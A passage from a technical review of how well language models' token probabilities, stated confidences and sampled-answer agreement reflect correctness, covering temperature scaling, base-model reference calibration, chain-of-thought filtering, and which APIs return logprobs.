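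The results after fine-tuning on a small dataset are less consistent. Rahmati and colleagues fitted temperatures on held-out data for LLaMA2-7B with two of the Bayesian adapters described earlier. For BLoB with only its mean weights, temperature scaling lowered the ECE on WinoGrande-small from 0.212 to 0.135, which is still high. For C-LoRA with ten samples, it raised the ECE from 0.040 to 0.063 on OpenBookQA and from 0.016 to 0.027 on BoolQ. They suggest that averaging the samples had already made the probabilities less extreme, so the temperature overcorrected them. But the fit could have chosen a temperature of 1, which would have left the probabilities unchanged. So either the held-out data did not represent the test questions well, or a lower log loss came with a higher ECE.

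Other methods predict the temperature. Thermometer, as Dhar and colleagues describe it, trains a small network to predict one temperature for each task from a language model's hidden states. It transfers to some extent between related tasks and within a family of models, but it needs the hidden states, which closed models do not provide. The method in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token.

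### The base model as a reference

A base model's calibration can be used in place of labels to correct a tuned model's probabilities. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give both models the same unlabelled questions. They then choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only the questions on which both models choose the same answer.

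Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3. If the tuned model also ranks A first, with a logit lead of 4, a temperature of 4.72 lowers its confidence from 0.98 to 0.7. If the tuned model ranks B first, no temperature can make A more likely than B, and raising the temperature only moves both probabilities towards 0.5. Including questions where the two models disagree when fitting the temperature would therefore make the tuned model underconfident.

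Luo and colleagues tested the method, which they call DACA, on 57 MMLU subjects and compared it with temperature scaling using a small labelled set for each subject. For Gemma 3 12B, the average ECE was 0.237 before correction, 0.086 with DACA and 0.097 with temperature scaling. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 0.129, 0.078 and 0.084. Some of the remaining error is probably chance, since many subjects have only about 100 test questions. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 75% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.08 on 100 questions spread evenly over five bins.

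The reference model can come from a different family than the model being corrected. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.212, which fell to 0.070 with the Gemma 3 12B base model as the reference and to 0.080 with the Llama 3 8B base model.

The same paper adds evidence on which training step causes the overconfidence. Before correction, a version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.149 on the medical questions after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RLVR. DACA lowered all three to between 0.046 and 0.060.

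Using only the questions where the models agree can make the tuned model's confidence too low on those questions and too high on the rest. Suppose a base model has a confidence of 0.7 on each of 100 questions and is right on 70. The tuned model agrees with it on 80, and 64 of those shared answers are right, or 80%. On the other 20 questions, the tuned model is right on 10. Matching the base model's confidence gives the tuned model 0.7 on the shared answers, which is too low. If its logits are similar on the other 20 questions, its confidence is also 0.7 there, which is too high.

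*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dual-Align, a follow-up method that uses both kinds of question. The method applies the output layer to the models' intermediate layers to get a predicted answer from each layer. On questions where the models disagree, the two sets of predictions usually separate sharply at one layer. From that layer on, Dual-Align compares how evenly each model's support for its own answer is spread over the layers, and chooses a temperature that makes the two spreads more alike. It combines this comparison with the one between the final probabilities. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

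| Tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

All three methods produce a single temperature, so the last three columns differ only in its value. Dual-Align almost matches the labelled version here, but its advantage was smaller for other Qwen2.5 models. For the 32B model, the ECE was 0.113 without correction, 0.110 with DACA and 0.092 with Dual-Align. A modest set of labelled questions is therefore still useful when one can be obtained.

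### When the questions or prompts change

Temperature scaling assumes that the labelled answers used to fit the temperature come from the same distribution as the later questions. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on a new subject but its logits look the same, the fitted temperature still gives a confidence of 0.80, and the ECE is 0.20. Lin and colleagues found this weakness when they applied a temperature fitted for OpenBookQA to MMLU questions.

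Scaling-binning has the same limitation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the number of examples in the prompt made its calibration worse. When they fitted it on SST-2 prompts without examples, it had an ECE of 0.062 on prompts with one example, compared with 0.007 when they fitted it on one-example prompts.

DACA and Dual-Align can set a new temperature using unlabelled questions on the new subject, which are usually easy to collect. Both methods rely on the base model being calibrated on that subject too. In the GPT-4o test, the base models' own ECEs were 0.044 (Gemma) and 0.095 (Llama), and Gemma, the better calibrated of the two, gave the better correction.

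The methods of Dhar and colleagues adapt to each prompt automatically, and CalibFormer worked on tasks and models it was not trained on. But to correct the model's confidence on a new question, the methods use only the examples and the model's probabilities. If the examples are much easier than the question, the model predicts their labels well, and the correction can leave its confidence in the new answer too high.

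## What token probabilities can still be used for, and the alternatives

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions. A wrong answer costs 10, and referring a question to staff costs 1. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $10(1-p)$ on average, which is below 1 when $p$ is above 0.9. The company should therefore use the model's answer when its confidence is at least 0.9 and refer the question otherwise.

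This rule fails when the model is overconfident. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, the company expects each one to cost 0.5 on average but pays 2. Referring those questions would have cost half as much.

### Uses that need calibration and uses that need only ranking

The 0.9 rule needs calibrated confidences because it compares them with a fixed number, and any calculation that multiplies a confidence by a cost needs them too. Other uses depend only on the order of the confidences. If staff have time to check a fifth of the answers, they can check the least confident fifth, whether those confidences are near 0.5 or near 0.97.

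If some of the answers have been graded, a good ranking can also make up for poor calibration. Suppose the model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 95% of them, and gives the other half a confidence of 0.95 and is right on 80% of them.

| Policy | Average cost per question |
|---|---|
| Answer at 0.9 or above (here, everything) | 1.25 |
| Refer everything | 1.00 |
| Answer at 0.97 or above | 0.75 |

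The cheapest policy uses the model's uncorrected probabilities and needs the graded answers only to find the threshold. If the model gave all these answers the same confidence, no threshold could separate the two halves. Even if that confidence were perfectly calibrated, at 0.875, the company's best option would be to refer everything, at a cost of 1.

Calibrated confidences make it easier to adjust the threshold when costs change. If a referral becomes half as expensive, the threshold for calibrated confidences moves to 0.95. A company that relies on ranking has to go back to its graded answers to find the new threshold.

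### Ranking multiple-choice answers in chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, requiring them to answer immediately with a letter. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. But for the ten most accurate models, the letter's probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones significantly better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. The average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B, which got 29.1% of the questions right, to 0.855 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 86.6% right.

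Across the 14 models, AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relation to accuracy (correlation −0.21). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect ranking, but not calibration, to improve as models become more capable.

Guessing may account for part of this trend, because no confidence can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, derives the highest possible AUROC for a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest. With accuracy $a$ and a chance rate of $c$, the share of questions it knows is $K$, and

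$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\max} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

With four options, this limit is 0.75 at an accuracy of 40% and 0.97 at 85%. A weak model's low AUROC can therefore result from guessing. But AUROC also differs between models with similar accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B answered 69.0% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.616, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 67.3% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.757.

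Plaut and colleagues also let the models decline to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1 or 2 points, so answering was worthwhile at an accuracy above 50% or 67%, respectively. A threshold chosen from only 20 graded questions improved the scores substantially. Twenty questions are too few for a strict rule such as the one in the company example, because a model with 90% accuracy gets 18 right on average, one with 80% accuracy gets 16, and chance typically moves either count by one or two.

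### Filtering chains of thought by token confidence

Rankings from token probabilities are less dependable after a chain of thought. In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B reason through questions from four datasets and computed four scores from the token probabilities of its replies. The scores had AUROCs between 0.383 and 0.598. Small networks trained to predict correctness from the model's internal states reached 0.604 to 0.759 from the same single reply, but they need access to those states and a set of graded answers.

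Althoubi reports that a higher probability on the answer token can even indicate that the answer is less likely to be correct. In a linear combination of six confidence signals, the log-probability of Qwen3 8B's answer had a positive weight with reasoning switched off and a negative weight with it switched on. But the weight describes only what the probability adds to the other five signals, one of which is agreement across samples, so the probability might still rank answers correctly on its own.

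Token probabilities can also help choose among several chains for the same problem. A method called DeepConf computes a confidence at each position $t$ from the 20 most probable next tokens:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \ln p_t^{(j)}$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very negative log probabilities, so $c_t$ is high. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over every stretch of 2,048 consecutive tokens and takes the lowest average as the chain's score. It then drops low-scoring chains from the majority vote, or stops them early to save computation.

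*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) tested this score on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling 16 chains for each of 500 mathematics problems. The AUROC compares right and wrong chains for the same problem, so the problem's difficulty cannot affect it.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Chain length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
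| Lowest average after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone ranked the chains as well as the confidence score or better, and with the effect of length removed, the score was no better than chance. This is because token confidence drifts slowly and has more chances to drift down in a longer chain, which lowers the minimum. When Mallappa extended the tested part of long MATH500 chains from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average confidence fell by 0.74. Randomly shuffling the same tokens, which removes the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15.

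Filtering did not consistently improve the vote either. On MATH500 there was almost no room for improvement, since the full vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%. The gap was larger on GSM8K, at 91.0% and 98.0%, but no score gave a consistent gain there. Larger models may behave differently.

Althoubi found a similar result when weighting votes by confidence instead of dropping chains. None of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset significantly improved on a plain majority vote of eight replies. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote 98.5% of the time.

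Length is also useful for comparing different problems and can be measured without logprobs. In Althoubi's tests, it had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where harder problems lead to longer solutions, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

### Four alternatives and their costs

| Confidence | What it computes | Cost beyond one reply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | Probability of "True" when the prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether it is correct | One short call that returns logprobs |
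| Stated confidence | A number or phrase the model writes with its answer | A few tokens |
| Agreement | Share of $K$ sampled replies that give the most common answer | $K-1$ further replies |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy of the shares after grouping $K$ replies by meaning | $K-1$ further replies and the grouping |

Agreement depends only on the share of replies that give the most common answer, while semantic entropy depends on the shares of all the groups. If seven of ten replies name Canberra and three name Sydney, agreement is 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61 nats. If the other three replies name three different cities, agreement is still 0.7 but the entropy is 0.94 nats. Entropy is not a probability, so comparing it with a probability threshold such as 0.9 requires a conversion fitted on graded answers.

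When answers are numbers or letters, grouping them by meaning only requires matching identical answers. Althoubi computed the entropy across these groups from eight answers per problem and found average AUROCs between 0.828 and 0.879 for the eight models. The entropy of the answer token was much less reliable, with an AUROC that ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across datasets for a single model.

Neither agreement nor semantic entropy can detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten replies name Sydney, agreement is 1 and the entropy is 0. *Too Consistent to Detect*, a 2025 paper by Tan, Sun and colleagues that Althoubi cites, tested this with 15 replies per question. Semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.88 when the replies differed, but only 0.46 when they all gave the same wrong answer.

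### A benchmark of long scientific answers

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, February 2026) is the broadest comparison. It evaluated 685,000 replies from up to 20 models on seven datasets, ranging from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. The only well-calibrated measure was agreement, computed from ten replies.

Under self-evaluation, many models had confidence near 1 whether or not the answer was right. Stated confidence was mostly one of a few high values, and in the instruction-tuned models it was unrelated to accuracy. OpenAI's open gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions.

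The benchmark also included claim-conditioned probability, which estimates for each token whether the likely alternatives would change the meaning, and multiplies the results. The product shrinks as replies get longer. If every token scored 0.99, a reply of 286 tokens, the average on the easiest arithmetic dataset, would score 0.06. A reply of 2,403 tokens, the average on a set of expert-level science questions called GPQA, would score about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

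The result for agreement is less general than it sounds. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the models about each option separately, so agreement on these questions measures the consistency of a yes-or-no judgment. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time. The paper's summary statistic, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, would be perfect even for a model that was overconfident by the same amount in every bin. The arithmetic datasets, where the models gave a number, are closer to ordinary use.

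Müller and colleagues also found that many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, and they argue that rescaling cannot restore the lost information. But probabilities near 1 can still rank answers, as Yaldiz and colleagues found for Qwen3 8B, so it is worth checking the AUROC on some graded answers before discarding the probabilities.

Among the reasoning models in the benchmark, letter probabilities were close to 0 or 1 in gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, but more spread out in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. However, Yaldiz and colleagues found near-certain answer tokens in the Qwen3 family, so the spread probably depends on the task and the prompt as well as the developer.

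### Why agreement can be too low or too high

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions. The entropy of the answer token after reasoning averaged 0.054 nats, with a median of 0, compared with an average of 0.223 nats over the whole chain. Agreement between sampled answers still reflects uncertainty about which chain the model writes, which is why it ranked answers better than their probabilities did in work by Welch and colleagues.

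The share of votes for an answer is still not the probability that it is right. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, and each reply has a 50% chance of being right. If the wrong answers are all different, two right replies are enough to win the vote. The winning answer has an average share of 50% but is right 99% of the time. If the wrong answers are all the same, the vote is between two equally likely answers. The winner has an average share of 62% but is right only 50% of the time.

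Agreement is therefore underconfident in the first case and overconfident in the second. Mathematics problems are often closer to the first, because they have many possible wrong answers. This fits the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured on GSM8K. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers.

Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match, using the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning switched on and off. For the 8B model, reasoning raised the rate from 14% to 26% on competition mathematics (AIME) and from 65% to 77% on GPQA. The rate rose in all ten comparisons across model sizes and datasets, so reasoning makes a unanimous wrong answer more likely on the problems a model gets wrong. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the replies were right, from 37% to 14% on average.

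On hard multiple-choice questions, answers with high agreement can still often be wrong. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the answers with the highest agreement were right 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model. The Llama model was right more often when agreement was low. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but never above 0.6. According to Althoubi's summary of that audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where agreement exceeded 0.8. Some of the agreement also came from the positions of the answer options. Before accepting every answer with at least 80% agreement, a company would need to check how often such answers are right on its own questions.

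### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Each additional vote requires a full chain of thought, and replies from the reasoning models in the February benchmark averaged 4,194 tokens on GPQA. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra replies help, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. The combined score is the plain average of agreement and the confidence stated in the replies that gave the winning answer. The table gives average AUROCs.

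| Confidence and number of replies | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

A score combining agreement between replies with stated confidence ranked answers better using two replies than either signal alone did using eight. One likely reason is that agreement between two replies can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie on agreement and the stated confidence can separate them. Agreement was the better single signal on law questions and competition mathematics.

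These results concern only ranking. Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, because stated confidences are often on the wrong scale and agreement depends on the number of replies. Either measure would need a further correction before it could be used in a decision that requires a probability.

### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Small models that answer without long reasoning often state a confidence that is almost useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its token probabilities from a single pass.

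*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't use long reasoning. The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. All the models had to solve the question, consider how sure they were and choose one of ten confidence levels.

Higher accuracy does not explain this result. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart GLM-4 (57.0% vs. 64.0%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 vs. 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 vs. 0.643). Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploring alternatives and backtracking, because calibration got worse when they removed these from the reasoning. The count of 33 may not be exact, because the tables give identical figures for two models, QwQ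 and Qwen3 in thinking mode.

Studies that reach the opposite conclusion mostly test whether more reasoning helps a model that already reasons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, from June 2025, found that reasoning models often stated a confidence above 85% for wrong answers. The effect of longer reasoning on calibration depended on whether accuracy improved. On GPQA, going from low to high reasoning effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved and ECE rose. More reasoning cannot supply a fact the model does not know, but it can make the model more confident in its guess.

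Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that larger reasoning budgets cause overconfidence, but their data provide little support for this claim. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.49 without reasoning to 0.25 with the largest budget. The experiment used 47 trick questions, and only 42% of the replies were usable. The reported ECEs are also smaller than these gaps, which is impossible.

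The two larger studies are compatible. Training a model to reason at length usually improves the calibration of its stated confidence, while extra reasoning helps mainly where it also produces more right answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, a fresh copy of the model searched the finished reasoning for flaws and then stated a new confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

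Training can improve stated confidence much more. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward equivalent to the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant confidence of 0.358 would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones.

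### Which interfaces return logprobs

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits, with or without reasoning. For closed models, access depends on the provider and the model. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, as of May 2026, parameter support differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a working request for the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason before answering. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for several GPT-5 models, though GPT-5.1 returned some logprobs. According to a third, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models had not offered logprobs since the first one, o1-preview.

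Microsoft's Azure service, which also hosts OpenAI's models, does not support logprobs for reasoning models either. The sample GPT-5 reply in Microsoft's documentation has an empty logprobs field. Support can change with each release, so developers should send a test request to the exact model before building on its logprobs. Without logprobs, they cannot use the probability of "True" for self-evaluation, but they can still use stated confidence, agreement and semantic entropy, which need only the text of the replies.
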